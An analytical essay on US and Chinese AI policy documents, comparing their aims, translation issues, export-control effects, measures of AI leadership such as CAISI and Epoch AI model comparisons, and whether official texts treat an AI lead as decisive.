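People who read only English can't see the connection. The official translation, quoted in Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *Why Should the “AI Plus” Initiative Be Fully Implemented* (2025), has "gain the edge in AI industrial application", and EUCLERA has "seize strategic advantages". CSET made its own translation of the Party's recommendations, the CCP Central Committee's *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), because its translation manager thought the official English "glosses over much of the nuance", and "gain the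 edge" is a fair example.

A few pages away, both texts still refer to the high ground of technology, so the change may not mean that Chinese leaders have given up on leading in AI technology and will settle for leading in its use. The Central Committee called for China to 抢占科技发展制高点, "seize the high ground of scientific and technological development", and the five-year plan lists AI first among the frontier technologies that matter for this. EUCLERA translates 制高点 as "a dominant position" in that sentence of the plan and as "strategic advantages" in another chapter. It uses "dominant position" again in the title of Chapter 10, this time for 主体地位, the status of companies as the main innovators within China. Ben Murphy of CSET prefers "mainstay status" in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan. Counting the word "dominant" in the English translation would therefore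 give a badly mistaken idea of the plan's foreign policy.

So the emphasis has moved towards applications, but the aim of leading in technology remains. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* similarly describes the priority as the broad use of AI across the economy "rather than focusing exclusively on frontier innovation". Johanna Costigan adds in the DigiChina forum that the plan mentions AGI only in terms of exploring "pathways" to it, and that the government's work report for 2026 left it out. She takes this to mean that officials consider AGI worth researching but don't want to stake the country's future on it.

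There are several plausible reasons for the new emphasis. China was short of the best chips, and when chips are scarce it is easier to lead in using AI than in training the largest models. The White House had also just named slow adoption as the main obstacle to benefiting from AI, and Beijing may have independently reached the same conclusion. The change in which ministry was in charge may also have mattered. The science ministry coordinated the 2017 plan, but the State Council gave AI Plus to the National Development and Reform Commission, whose economic planners would be expected to write about factories.

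### Did the controls cause the turn to self-reliance?

Self-reliance was already a major aim of Chinese policy before the US chip controls of October 2022. The State Council listed high-end chips among China's weaknesses in 2017. Xi wanted core AI technologies in Chinese hands in 2018, and the 14th Five-Year Plan gave self-reliance high status in March 2021. Xi delivered his report to the Party Congress nine days after the Commerce Department issued the controls, but Party officials spend months drafting such a report, so the passages on self-reliance were almost certainly finished before the controls came out.

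These dates show that the aim predates the October 2022 controls, though earlier American pressure may still have prompted it. In April 2018, six months before Xi's speech, the US government cut the telecoms company ZTE off from American components. It put Huawei under similar restrictions in 2019 and tightened them in 2020, while officials were preparing the 14th plan. Even the 2017 plan came two years after the US government stopped Intel from supplying processors for Chinese supercomputers. But Chinese industrial policy aimed to replace foreign technology well before these restrictions, and "indigenous innovation" was already a national slogan in 2006.

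The controls did make officials pursue the aim more urgently. Paul Triolo, now at the Asia Society, argues in the DigiChina forum that the 14th plan treated chips and AI as ordinary matters of modernisation, while the 15th is much more explicit about breaking bottlenecks and keeping control of critical technologies. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted six mentions of AI in the 14th plan and 52 in the 15th. This count is weaker evidence about the controls, because ChatGPT also appeared between the two plans and governments everywhere began to write more about AI.

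Policies that only make sense when chips are scarce are better evidence. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China points to three of them in the plan:

- a national network that sends computing work to data centres with spare capacity
- central control over where local governments build new data centres
- a push to move organisations onto large public cloud services, which use chips more efficiently than many small installations

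Schaefer reports that about 28% of Chinese organisations use the cloud, compared with roughly 60% in the United States. The Chinese government would have less reason to worry about idle chips if it could buy as many advanced ones as it liked. Schaefer thinks the state can do little more to speed up chip engineering but can still help by making better use of existing hardware.

The controls also pushed companies towards the domestic chips that the state already wanted them to use. While Nvidia's best chips were available, a Chinese AI company that bought domestic ones was accepting a worse product for the good of the country. The controls took away much of that choice, and the government has since made Chinese chips cheaper to use. According to Charles Sun of Yale in the DigiChina forum, the finance ministry has proposed a 20% price preference for domestic products when the government compares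 bids, and subsidies have reportedly halved electricity costs at some data centres that use Chinese processors. Zhipu, a model developer, adapted its models to Huawei and Cambricon chips before the plan was final, because public contracts now largely require it.

Most likely, Chinese leaders wanted self-reliance long before 2022, earlier American restrictions made it a priority, and the chip controls gave officials and companies a shared interest in paying for it. This does not mean that China would have done the same without the controls, since governments often keep an aim in their plans for decades without spending much on it.

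### Confidence and control

Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, argue that Chinese AI policy follows the leaders' sense of how strong they are. When leaders feel technologically weak, they loosen the rules and use technology to promote growth. When they feel strong, they tighten political control. Singer and Sheehan divide the years since 2017 into four periods:

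| Period | How leaders saw Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Steady growth | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the United States, or ahead in places | Strong rebound in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies, rules on algorithms |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Weak | Softer rules, more help for developers |
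| From early 2025 | Close to the frontier, after DeepSeek | Still weak | Not yet clear in July 2025 |

In April 2023, China's internet regulator proposed that developers of generative AI guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data, which was effectively impossible. Scholars objected publicly, companies lobbied, and the final version in July was much easier to meet. Before ChatGPT, when the government was more confident, it had been willing to wreck whole industries, such as private tutoring, for political reasons.

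Singer and Sheehan write that the chip controls seemed in late 2022 to threaten the survival of Chinese AI development, but their effect was modest because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and could buy Nvidia's redesigned ones. On this account, Chinese leaders were responding more to what they feared in 2022 than to any shortage they had yet experienced.

The argument works well for regulation but less well for self-reliance, which should have faded in the confident years if it were mainly a reaction to weakness. Instead, the 14th Five-Year Plan raised its status in 2021, when, according to Singer and Sheehan, many in the Party thought China had caught up with the United States. Xi stressed it again in April 2025, soon after DeepSeek had restored that confidence. Leaders can be confident in Chinese models and still worry about the foreign chips used to train them.

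There is also little history to test the argument on. Before 2025, technological confidence and economic growth rose and fell together, so we can't tell which of them drove policy. Singer and Sheehan recognise this and call 2025 the first time the two moved apart. A month after their paper, the State Council published its AI Plus opinions, which favour growth. According to Zhang, Zhou Hui, a legal scholar who helped draft them, told an interviewer that the drafters agreed that "a lack of development would be the biggest safety risk". Singer and Sheehan found nearly the same line, a common one in Party circles, in the title of a Chinese scholar's analysis of the softened 2023 rules. The line's continued use after DeepSeek suggests that a weak economy can keep policy permissive even when leaders are confident about the technology, though a single policy document isn't enough to establish this.

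### Equality and shared benefit

The Chinese government uses very different language about AI when it writes for foreign readers. In October 2023 Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum in Beijing for countries in his Belt and Road infrastructure programme. The initiative says that every country, whatever its size or political system, has an equal right to develop and use AI, and it opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The US had tightened its chip controls the day before the announcement. The timing was probably a coincidence, but most of the audience must have understood that he meant the US controls.

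The longer Global AI Governance Action Plan followed on 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its own Action Plan. Premier Li Qiang presented it at an AI conference in Shanghai and proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, possibly with headquarters in the city. Cao (2025) writes in *Nation helps to boost AI development, governance*, an article in the state-run China Daily, that the conference "adopted" the plan. But Graham Webster, now at Stanford, attended the conference and told Hendrix (2025), in *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan*, that no other governments or organisations had signed on and that nothing in the plan committed China to a specific action. He called much of it "vibes-based".

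There is still a reasonable case for believing the language of equality. Chinese diplomats have talked this way for many years, as Webster noted, so they did not invent it to embarrass Trump. It also appears in texts written mainly for Chinese officials. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI could be an "international public good". The State Council repeated the phrase in its AI Plus opinions and told ministries to help poorer countries build up their AI capabilities. The five-year plan lists the proposed organisation among the government's tasks, so officials have to work on it. Chinese companies have released strong models that anyone can download, including their American competitors. China also has an obvious interest in the principle that nobody should be denied technology, because it is under export controls itself.

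That last point is also a reason to doubt the language, because a principle is poor evidence of generosity when whoever states it gives up nothing. The preference for the United Nations has a similar explanation. Webster pointed out that China has a veto in the Security Council and likes decisions to be made where it can block them. Open models also suit Chinese companies commercially. Sun argues that when computing power is scarce, it is rational to give the model away and compete on efficiency. Chorzempa adds that the five-year plan leaves companies such as Alibaba free to close their models later.

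The government also restricts AI staff more than it restricts AI models. Singer and Sheehan cite reports that officials in Zhejiang told recruiters to stop approaching DeepSeek's staff, and that some employees had handed in their passports because they might know state secrets. The five-year plan refers to "strategic initiative in fierce international competition" and tells officials to strengthen China's "competitive advantages in rare earths", on which foreign manufacturers depend. This suggests that the government objects to China's own technological dependence rather than to dependence in general. The defence publisher Janes reports that the plan also gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, which the texts for foreign readers do not mention.

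The language is most credible as a statement about access, because Beijing very likely does want more countries to use AI and to get it from China on easy terms. It is poor evidence that Beijing wants no country to be ahead, since a supplier can share its products widely and still lead. CCAS's *CHINA-INTERNAL* reports that Tan Tieniu recommended a similar approach in his 2018 lecture to China's legislators: he wanted China to export its home-grown AI technology to developing countries.

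## How the documents measure AI leadership

Officials who promise AI leadership or dominance rarely explain how to tell whether they have it, but they do use measures of it, some stated and some implied by their orders to agencies. The table compares seven of these measures across the four central documents and the State Council's "AI Plus" opinions of August 2025. A dash means that the measure plays little or no part in that text.

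| Yardstick | 2017 plan | Commission report | 2024 memorandum | AI Plus opinions | Action Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best models | "World-leading" technology by 2030 | – | A lead in "foundational capabilities" | Better models, no rank | Most powerful systems in the world |
| Compute | High-end chips, a weakness | Two generations ahead in chips | Chips and electricity | Breakthroughs in AI chips | Chips, data centres, electricity |
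| Industry output | 1 trillion yuan by 2030 | – | Companies' relative advantage | AI as a source of growth | Largest ecosystem |
| Adoption | Wide use, no rate | "AI-ready" forces by 2025 | Faster use by security agencies | 70% by 2027, 90% by 2030 | Lead the world in uses |
| Standards | Joint international standards | Coalition of allies | Global norms | Influential open-source projects | American standards abroad |
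| Talent | More top researchers | Fellowships, immigration | Skilled foreigners | Rewards for open-source work | Trained workers |
| Papers and patents | Second in the world | Better patent policy | – | – | – |

Only two entries, China's 2017 output target and its AI Plus adoption targets, include both a number and a date. Neither compares China with another country. The Commission gave a number for chips but no date, and for the armed forces it gave only a date.

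The Action Plan's web page says America currently leads in data centre construction, computing hardware performance and models. It uses measures that favour the United States and omits electricity supply.

### How far apart are the best models?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, compares Chinese AI models with American ones. After testing DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) estimated that the model was about eight months behind the frontier.

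Its evaluators ran nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. They combined the results with a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

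The evaluators estimated the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together, giving the five fields equal weight. DeepSeek V4 scored close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times DeepSeek V4's. DeepSeek V4 would solve about 7% of the tasks that GPT-5.5 had an even chance of solving.

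The average combines very different results across fields. DeepSeek V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 on three sets of competition mathematics problems, but scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78% at translating programs into other programming languages, and an estimated 32% against 71% on hacking challenges.

The same model was only about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report. CAISI's figure is probably more accurate, because CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and included private tests, which a developer can't easily train for. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also warned that faulty hosting can make open models look worse than they are. CAISI guarded against this by running DeepSeek V4 on cloud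 machines it had set up itself and reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores.

CAISI is not neutral, since it is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls. It is unclear which way this would bias the result, because a wide gap between US and Chinese AI suggests that the controls work, while a narrow one can justify more of them. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out that CAISI's chart showed a widening gap, whereas an index by the company Artificial Analysis showed a fairly steady one.

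A later test found a smaller lag. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model level with GPT-5.2 overall and with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking. The models' release dates put GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall and about four months behind in hacking.

A lag in months can also make a large difference in ability look small. CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), jointly tested the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it beat GLM-5.2 but never managed to run its own code on the target in 41 exploit tasks, while the most capable models did so in about 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, and the best American models averaged 28.5.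 The network had no active defenders, so this doesn't show how either side's models would do against a real company. The evaluators had also switched off some of the American models' safeguards, which ordinary users can't do.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. This lag measures how long ago a closed model reached the open model's level, not how long the open model will need to catch up. The gap in points was about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, an improvement that took OpenAI more than eight months. The estimate isn't strictly a US-China comparison, though Chinese companies make most of the leading open models. When Epoch AI compared the two countries directly, it found that Chinese models had trailed US ones by seven months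 on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

The *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, concluded that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". In March 2026 the top American model led the top Chinese one by 2.7%. According to Fortune (2026), the comparison uses Arena scores, which are based on people's choices between two models' answers.

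A percentage of such a score means little, because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the percentage gap without changing any ranking. If the top scores are near 1,500 and work like chess ratings, 2.7% is about 40 points, and users would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. That is a small lead in everyday conversation, where users may not notice the abilities that CAISI tests. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap in October at around 3%, "the lowest on record", which can't be right if the same measure stood at 2.7% in March.

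According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the best American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index by late November, and the best Chinese model scored 47. The article estimated that Chinese models lagged by up to nine months. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, and Chinese models did slightly worse on the added tests, so the change may explain part of the drop.

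| Measured by | What was compared | Chinese or open models' lag |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, March | Best US and Chinese models, by users' preferences | 2.7% |
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier, five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May | Best open and best closed models | 4 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 and earlier US models | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best US and Chinese models on Epoch AI's index | 7 months on average |
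| Tom's Hardware, November | Best US and Chinese models on one index | 18 points, up to 9 months |

The United States is ahead in every row. The size of the lead depends on which tests evaluators give and whether they report it in months, points or percentages.

### Chips, money, use and people

Comparing the two countries' compute is harder because companies don't publish full counts of their chips. Tom's Hardware compared individual chips instead. Nvidia's Rubin R200 performs 50 quadrillion low-precision operations a second when running a trained model, against 2 quadrillion for Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT. The R200 also has twice the memory. This comparison doesn't measure how many chips each country has, and Chinese developers have also rented foreign chips.

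Compute is also an imprecise measure of performance. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 11 times as much compute to train GPT-5 as Moonshot did for Kimi K2.5, which came out less than six months later. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 scored 150 and Kimi K2.5 scored 148. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but even if it were several times too high, Moonshot would have needed much less compute. A developer that is behind can learn from what the leader has published, and sometimes from the leader's model.

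China's official total for **industry output** was more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, or about $167 billion. No American total clearly counts the same things. The Action Plan's "largest ecosystem" has no official measure. Private investment is the usual substitute, and The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports Stanford figures of $285.9 billion for the United States and $12.4 billion for China. These figures measure spending rather than output, and they leave out much of what the Chinese state spends.

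On **adoption**, Stanford HAI reports that 88% of organisations use AI. That figure doesn't separate the US from China, or a company that redesigned its factory from one whose staff draft emails with a chatbot. Cloud computing use is a rough proxy for AI adoption because many organisations use AI through the cloud. By Kendra Schaefer's figures, Chinese organisations are about half as likely as American ones to use cloud computing.

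Sales abroad are another kind of adoption, but a product's nationality can be unclear. CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, in 2025, found that DeepSeek's models lagged in adoption but were adding to a rapid rise in the global use of Chinese models. The American company Cursor built its coding model on a Chinese open model, according to The Decoder, so officials in either country could count Cursor's customers as users of their own country's AI.

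There is no agreed way to measure leadership in technical standards. Counting the proposals each country submits to international bodies would favor countries that submit many proposals, even if few had any influence. It would also miss informal standards, such as the software that engineers everywhere learn first, which may matter most.

The available talent figures are also partial. The Next Web reports that migration of AI talent to the United States fell by 89%. That is bad for the American approach of recruiting abroad, but the figure measures arrivals, not how many good researchers either country has. Officials also use "talent" to mean different groups of people. Zhang notes that the Action Plan calls for many more electricians and air-conditioning technicians, because data centres need them.

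China leads most clearly in papers and patents, with 69.7% of global AI patent filings and 23.2% of publications, according to The Next Web. Patent counts are a weak measure of quality, however, and China Internet Watch's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* reports that American patents receive more citations from later patents. An automatic summary by Caixin Global (2026) gives the United States 50 notable models and China 30.

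### Ranking the two countries three ways

The choice of yardsticks can settle the ranking. Suppose an official compares the countries by their best models, private investment and patents, using the Stanford figures:

| Yardstick | Leader | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Best model, by users' preferences | United States | 2.7% |
| Private investment | United States | 23 to 1 |
| Patent filings | China | At least 2.3 to 1 |

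The United States leads on two of the three measures. The official could put China ahead on two of three by replacing private investment with industrial robots, of which China installs nine times as many as the United States. Replacing users' preferences with CAISI's tests would keep the United States ahead in models but turn a barely noticeable lead into a large one.

Averaging the three measures would not help, because someone has to decide how much each counts, and that depends on what the lead would be used for. A general worried about cyberattacks should care most about the hacking tests, and a finance minister about adoption.

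### Spreading a technology or inventing it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that governments use the wrong measures of leadership. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he claims that a country gains lasting economic power from a general-purpose technology (one with uses across the whole economy) mainly by spreading it through many industries, and less by inventing it first or dominating the new industry that makes it.

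The United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, although Germany was ahead in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries of the time. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American manufacturing, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. Many people expected Japan to overtake the United States in the 1980s, when it led in memory chips and consumer electronics. Ding argues that it didn't because computers spread more widely through the American economy and American universities trained far more people to program them.

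If he is right about AI, an eight-month lead in models matters far less than a lead in adoption, and training thousands of competent engineers matters more than recruiting a few famous researchers. Price would matter too, since a hospital or a small factory may prefer a cheap model that is good enough. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than the American model closest to it in ability on five of seven benchmarks. Both governments have partly accepted this view. The State Council has set AI Plus targets, and the White House has complained about slow adoption.

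The argument is limited because it rests on only a few industrial revolutions, whose benefits took decades to arrive. It is also about economic growth, whereas a country that suddenly gained a much better cyberweapon would have a military advantage before its factories adopted the new technology.

The main reply is that AI may differ from machine tools because it can help improve itself. The Decoder suggests that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, may be betting on this when he prioritizes smarter models over cheaper ones. It also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers all say their own models are speeding up their research. Being first could then matter again, because the leader would use its better model to pull further ahead.

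Suppose a rival is eight months behind, and the leader's newest model doubles the pace of its research. Over the next eight months, the leader makes 16 months' worth of progress at the old pace and the rival makes eight. The rival now has a model as good as the one that sped up the leader, so its research doubles in pace too, and it reaches the leader's new position eight months after the leader did. The rival is still eight months behind, but the gap in ability has doubled. If each new model speeds up research again, that gap keeps growing.

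Whether this restores the value of being first depends on what the leader can do with the larger gap during those eight months and whether it can keep its methods and models to itself. It also depends on chips, because faster research needs more computing power to test its ideas. So far the evidence for a large speed-up comes mostly from developers, who have an interest in reporting one. Ding's argument has better historical support, but no earlier technology did its own research. Someone who finds the reply convincing would measure leadership by the best models and compute, while someone who doesn't would measure it by adoption.

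### Goals that nobody can score

An aim needs a measure and an endpoint before anyone can say a country has achieved it. China's trillion-yuan target has both, and according to official figures China passed it in 2025. The Commission's goal of a two-generation lead in chips came close to having both.

The Action Plan doesn't specify which measures count toward "global dominance." A White House official could cite CAISI's results to claim that America has won, a critic could cite patents, robots or electricity to claim that it is losing, and both would be using real figures. The State Council's 2017 plan likewise doesn't specify how much of AI "world-leading overall" covers or who should judge.

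Officials can't declare such a goal met without dispute, but they don't have to admit failure either. If American models fall behind, officials can emphasise chips instead, or exports if chips fall behind. A policy adopted to win the race can therefore continue whatever the results, since none of them would end the race.

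## Whether official texts call an AI lead decisive

The AI race would have an end if the first country to build a capable enough system could then stay ahead of everyone else for good. A government that expects this has to accept four claims, each of which depends on the ones before it:

1. AI will reach AGI or begin to improve itself.
2. The leading country's margin will then grow.
3. The leader will turn its margin into military or economic power before rivals can respond.
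4. The rivals will never be able to reverse the result.

Someone who accepts claims 1 to 3 believes in a decisive advantage, and claim 4 makes it permanent.

An official who gives each of the four claims an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument about a 41% chance. At 50% each, that falls to about 6%. Even a 6% chance could justify heavy spending if losing meant permanent subordination, so officials can act on the argument without expecting it to be right. We should therefore look for hedged versions of the claims in their texts as well as confident ones.

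### Objections and replies

AI may never reach AGI or improve itself. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing who often meets Chinese officials, compares American hopes for AGI to the Daoist pursuit of immortality. Di thinks AI may keep getting closer to the goal without ever reaching it. A more practical objection is that an AI that could do research changes nothing until people rely on it, and large organisations have been slow to rely on AI.

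The best reply is that an AI company's engineers can use a new model as soon as they have trained it, and much of their work is software, which they can change without waiting for a regulator or rebuilding a factory. Developers already report that their models speed up their research. Di wrote in 2025 that some firms had found AI made programming less efficient, but that evidence quickly became outdated. Slow adoption is a much better objection to claim 3, because armies and factories have to change how they work before they benefit much from a better model.

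An AI lead may not grow, because rivals can copy or steal what the leader has made. Biden wrote in the 2024 memorandum that foreign states "almost certainly" aim to obtain American AI advances, and that they had previously used research partnerships, investments, insiders and hacking to gain access to American science. He also worried about foreign laws that force companies to hand over technology or store data locally. The most valuable target is what he called "critical technical artifacts", such as a model's weights.

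One reply is that a stolen model goes out of date within months if the leader's models improve every few weeks, and that the thief still needs chips to run it. But if the model itself is doing the research, a single theft at the right moment gives the rival what was widening the gap. Claim 2 therefore depends on the science, on security at a few data centres, and on who has the chips.

Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to turning an AI lead into power before rivals can respond. Suppose a rival can launch 300 warheads, and the leading country's AI-designed defences stop 99% of them. Three would still arrive, and each could destroy the centre of a large city. Few leaders would accept that risk to win a dispute.

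A leader might not have to threaten its rival's survival, though. It could win many smaller contests without giving the rival a reason to use its nuclear weapons, since no government would start a nuclear war because foreign companies had taken its customers or because its hackers kept losing. This is a good reply, but winning that way takes years, and claim 3 requires the leader to win before the rival can respond.

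**The result is irreversible.** A losing state can disperse its forces, disconnect vital systems from networks, ally with other worried states, or look for cheap ways to defeat expensive weapons. The best reply is that the leader would use its advantage to prevent this, for example by disabling the rival's data centres and chip factories, and doing so again whenever the rival rebuilt them. But such attacks would be acts of war against a nuclear power, so the objection to claim 3 applies again. The leader's own government would also have to stay united and willing to do this for as long as the advantage was supposed to last.

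### The four documents against the four claims

In the table, "asserted" means that the document states the whole claim, "implied" means that it states part of the claim or suggests it, and "denied" means that it includes a statement that conflicts with the claim. Each cell gives the closest wording in the document.

| Document | 1. AGI or self-improvement | 2. Growing margin | 3. Power before rivals respond | 4. No reversal |
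|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2017 plan | **Implied:** systems that "approach or exceed human intelligence levels" | **Absent:** "build China's first-mover advantage" | **Absent:** "elevate national defense strength" | **Absent:** "seize the major historic opportunity" |
| The Commission report | **Absent:** AI so far has "narrow and deep competencies" | **Implied:** advances "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages" | **Implied:** defending without AI is "an invitation to disaster" | **Absent:** "America's room for maneuver is shrinking" |
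| The 2024 memorandum | **Implied:** AI "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose" | **Denied:** "competitors are working hard to catch up" | **Implied:** earlier technologies gave "a decisive edge" | **Absent:** losing the lead would "greatly harm" security |
| The Action Plan | **Absent:** language models "show promise in formulating hypotheses and designing experiments" | **Absent:** a "preview" of what adversaries will have "in the near future" | **Implied:** "broad economic and military benefits" | **Absent:** "achieve and maintain" unchallenged dominance |

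The drafters didn't assert any of the four claims in any of the documents. Several of the other marks are open to dispute.

#### Claim 1

The mark for the 2017 plan is generous because the State Council was setting a research goal rather than making a forecast, and it was writing about people and machines working together rather than a machine that thinks at that level alone. But a government that sets such a goal presumably thinks it is achievable.

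Biden hedged more but gave reasons. He wrote that nobody can predict technological change with certainty, but that the forces behind recent progress, including "compounding algorithmic improvements", showed "little sign of abating". He also ordered tests for models that could build other dangerous models. Together, these statements and tests come fairly close to describing AI self-improvement, although he treated it as a hazard.

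The Commission could arguably be rated "implied" too. *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, the NSCAI report's introduction to the technology, lists "more general" AI among the frontiers of research. The commissioners expected researchers to spend the next decade making systems more "generalizable", among other things, but took no view on whether they would succeed. They wrote that existing AI differed fundamentally from human abilities and that even the best systems lacked common sense. They also called forecasting difficult, noting that few people five years earlier had foreseen machines that write almost like humans.

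The Action Plan's sentence about hypotheses and experiments comes from a passage on using AI in science generally. An AI that designs chemistry experiments might one day design experiments in AI research, but the Action Plan doesn't say this.

#### Claim 2

The most important dispute is about the 2017 plan. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) find claim 2 in the phrase "first-mover advantage". They expect AI to produce better versions of itself, so they write that, for AI, the phrase implies "an ever-widening gap" between China and less capable countries.

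The explanation about self-improving AI comes from Hannas and colleagues. If the State Council meant the same thing, China's main AI plan would contain the central idea of the decisive-lead argument, and the mark should be "implied". But the Chinese phrase is an ordinary term in business economics. In DigiChina's translation, it appears once in the plan's opening paragraph and once in a principle about long-term research funding, with no mention of self-improvement in either place. The nearest support is a line about "chain-style breakthroughs", which describes theory, software and hardware advancing together. Such breakthroughs could help the leading country, but they could equally help a country that joins late, as China hoped to do.

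The Commission's "implied" is also doubtful. Elsewhere in the report, the Commission wrote that the American margin was narrowing. If AI advances always favoured whoever moved first, that margin should have been widening, because the United States was ahead. Both statements can be true if the leader's advantage only starts to compound once AI is more capable, but the Commission didn't make that argument.

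Biden's memorandum is the only text classified as "denied" on whether an AI lead is decisive. Biden warned that rivals could soon outspend American developers unless the government helped. This warning may describe only the years before AI can improve itself, after which a runaway lead could still be possible, so the denial applies only to the near future.

The Action Plan's "preview" sentence also comes close to denying that an AI lead is decisive, but rivals could soon match today's American models and still fall further behind in ability. The plan's argument about standards describes a self-reinforcing market share, but it doesn't depend on AGI.

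#### Claim 3

A stricter reader could change all three "implied" marks to "absent". Each US text connects AI with power, but none argues that a country with somewhat better AI could act before a rival with somewhat worse AI could respond. The Commission was warning about a defender with no AI, Biden's examples were technologies that other countries also acquired, and the Action Plan gives no timetable for the benefits it describes.

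NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* also describes a slower route to power, in which the country with "the most resilient and productive economic base" will be "best positioned" to lead the world. An economic base takes decades to build, and "best positioned" means only that the country has better odds than the others.

#### Claim 4

The official texts do not come close to calling an AI lead decisive. The nearest passage is in the Commission chairs' letter, where Schmidt and Work quote Henry Kissinger's point that leaders are most free to act when they know least, and have often lost that freedom by the time they know more. The chairs added that America's room for manoeuvre was shrinking. This is a general argument against waiting, which applies just as well to pandemics or government debt.

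The State Council's phrase "historic opportunity" is similar, since an opportunity can pass. The Action Plan opens with a quotation in which Trump calls for the United States to "maintain" dominance as well as achieve it, which implies that dominance could be lost.

### Official texts that come closer

The US text closest to claim 1 comes from another advisory body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, whose 12 members are appointed by congressional leaders. Its *2024 Annual Report to Congress*, published that November, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI, which it defined as AI that matches or beats people in every kind of thinking. The report also recommended long-term contracts for the leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the supplies they would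 need.

The members evidently thought AGI was achievable, since they recommended racing to acquire it. The comparison with the Manhattan Project also suggests claims 2 and 3, since the atomic bomb made the United States the only nuclear power. But the recommendation doesn't explain how an AGI lead would grow or why China couldn't undo it. Taken literally, the comparison even counts against these claims, because the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years and didn't stop the Soviet Union from blockading Berlin.

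The recommendation also had little authority, because it was only the members' advice to Congress and did not commit any official to it. A year later Trump used the same comparison in a text that does bind officials, the order that created the Genesis Mission, where he called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". But the effort he described was to use AI for scientific discovery, and he left out the race to AGI.

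Trump's national security memorandum of June 2026 has the most authority of the texts with strong language. Its phrase "decisive and enduring AI advantage" is close to the conclusion of the four-claim argument, but Trump stated it without the supporting claims. A reader can't tell whether he expected self-improving AI or only wanted the armed forces to have the best software.

### What US officials have said

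In speeches, interviews and posts, US officials have taken both sides on whether an AI lead is decisive. The clearest rejection came from David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, in August 2025, less than three weeks after he signed the introduction to the Action Plan. He wrote on X that it had been wrong to predict a "rapid take-off" in which the leading model would improve itself, "leaving others in the dust". Instead, he wrote, the leading models were clustering at similar levels of performance.

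This is strong evidence that at least one of the officials behind "dominance" did not base it on claims 1 and 2. But he was mostly comparing companies, and several American companies could be level with each other while all of them pulled away from China. We also can't infer from the clustering he saw in 2025 what will happen once models do much more of the research.

Vice President J.D. Vance sounded more worried in May 2025, when the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could pause AI development if it became too dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause, and Americans might then be "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." If he meant this literally, he was describing a decisive Chinese advantage. But he raised it as a question in a long interview, and he didn't explain how a pause would lead to enslavement.

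Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden's White House on AI, was more careful in a March 2025 interview with Ezra Klein of the same newspaper, after leaving office. He said that AGI would bring profound economic, military and intelligence capabilities, and that the United States had to keep leading. His remarks leave open how long the first country to develop AGI would be the only one to have it. They suggest that people in Biden's White House were thinking about AGI even though the memorandum never uses the term.

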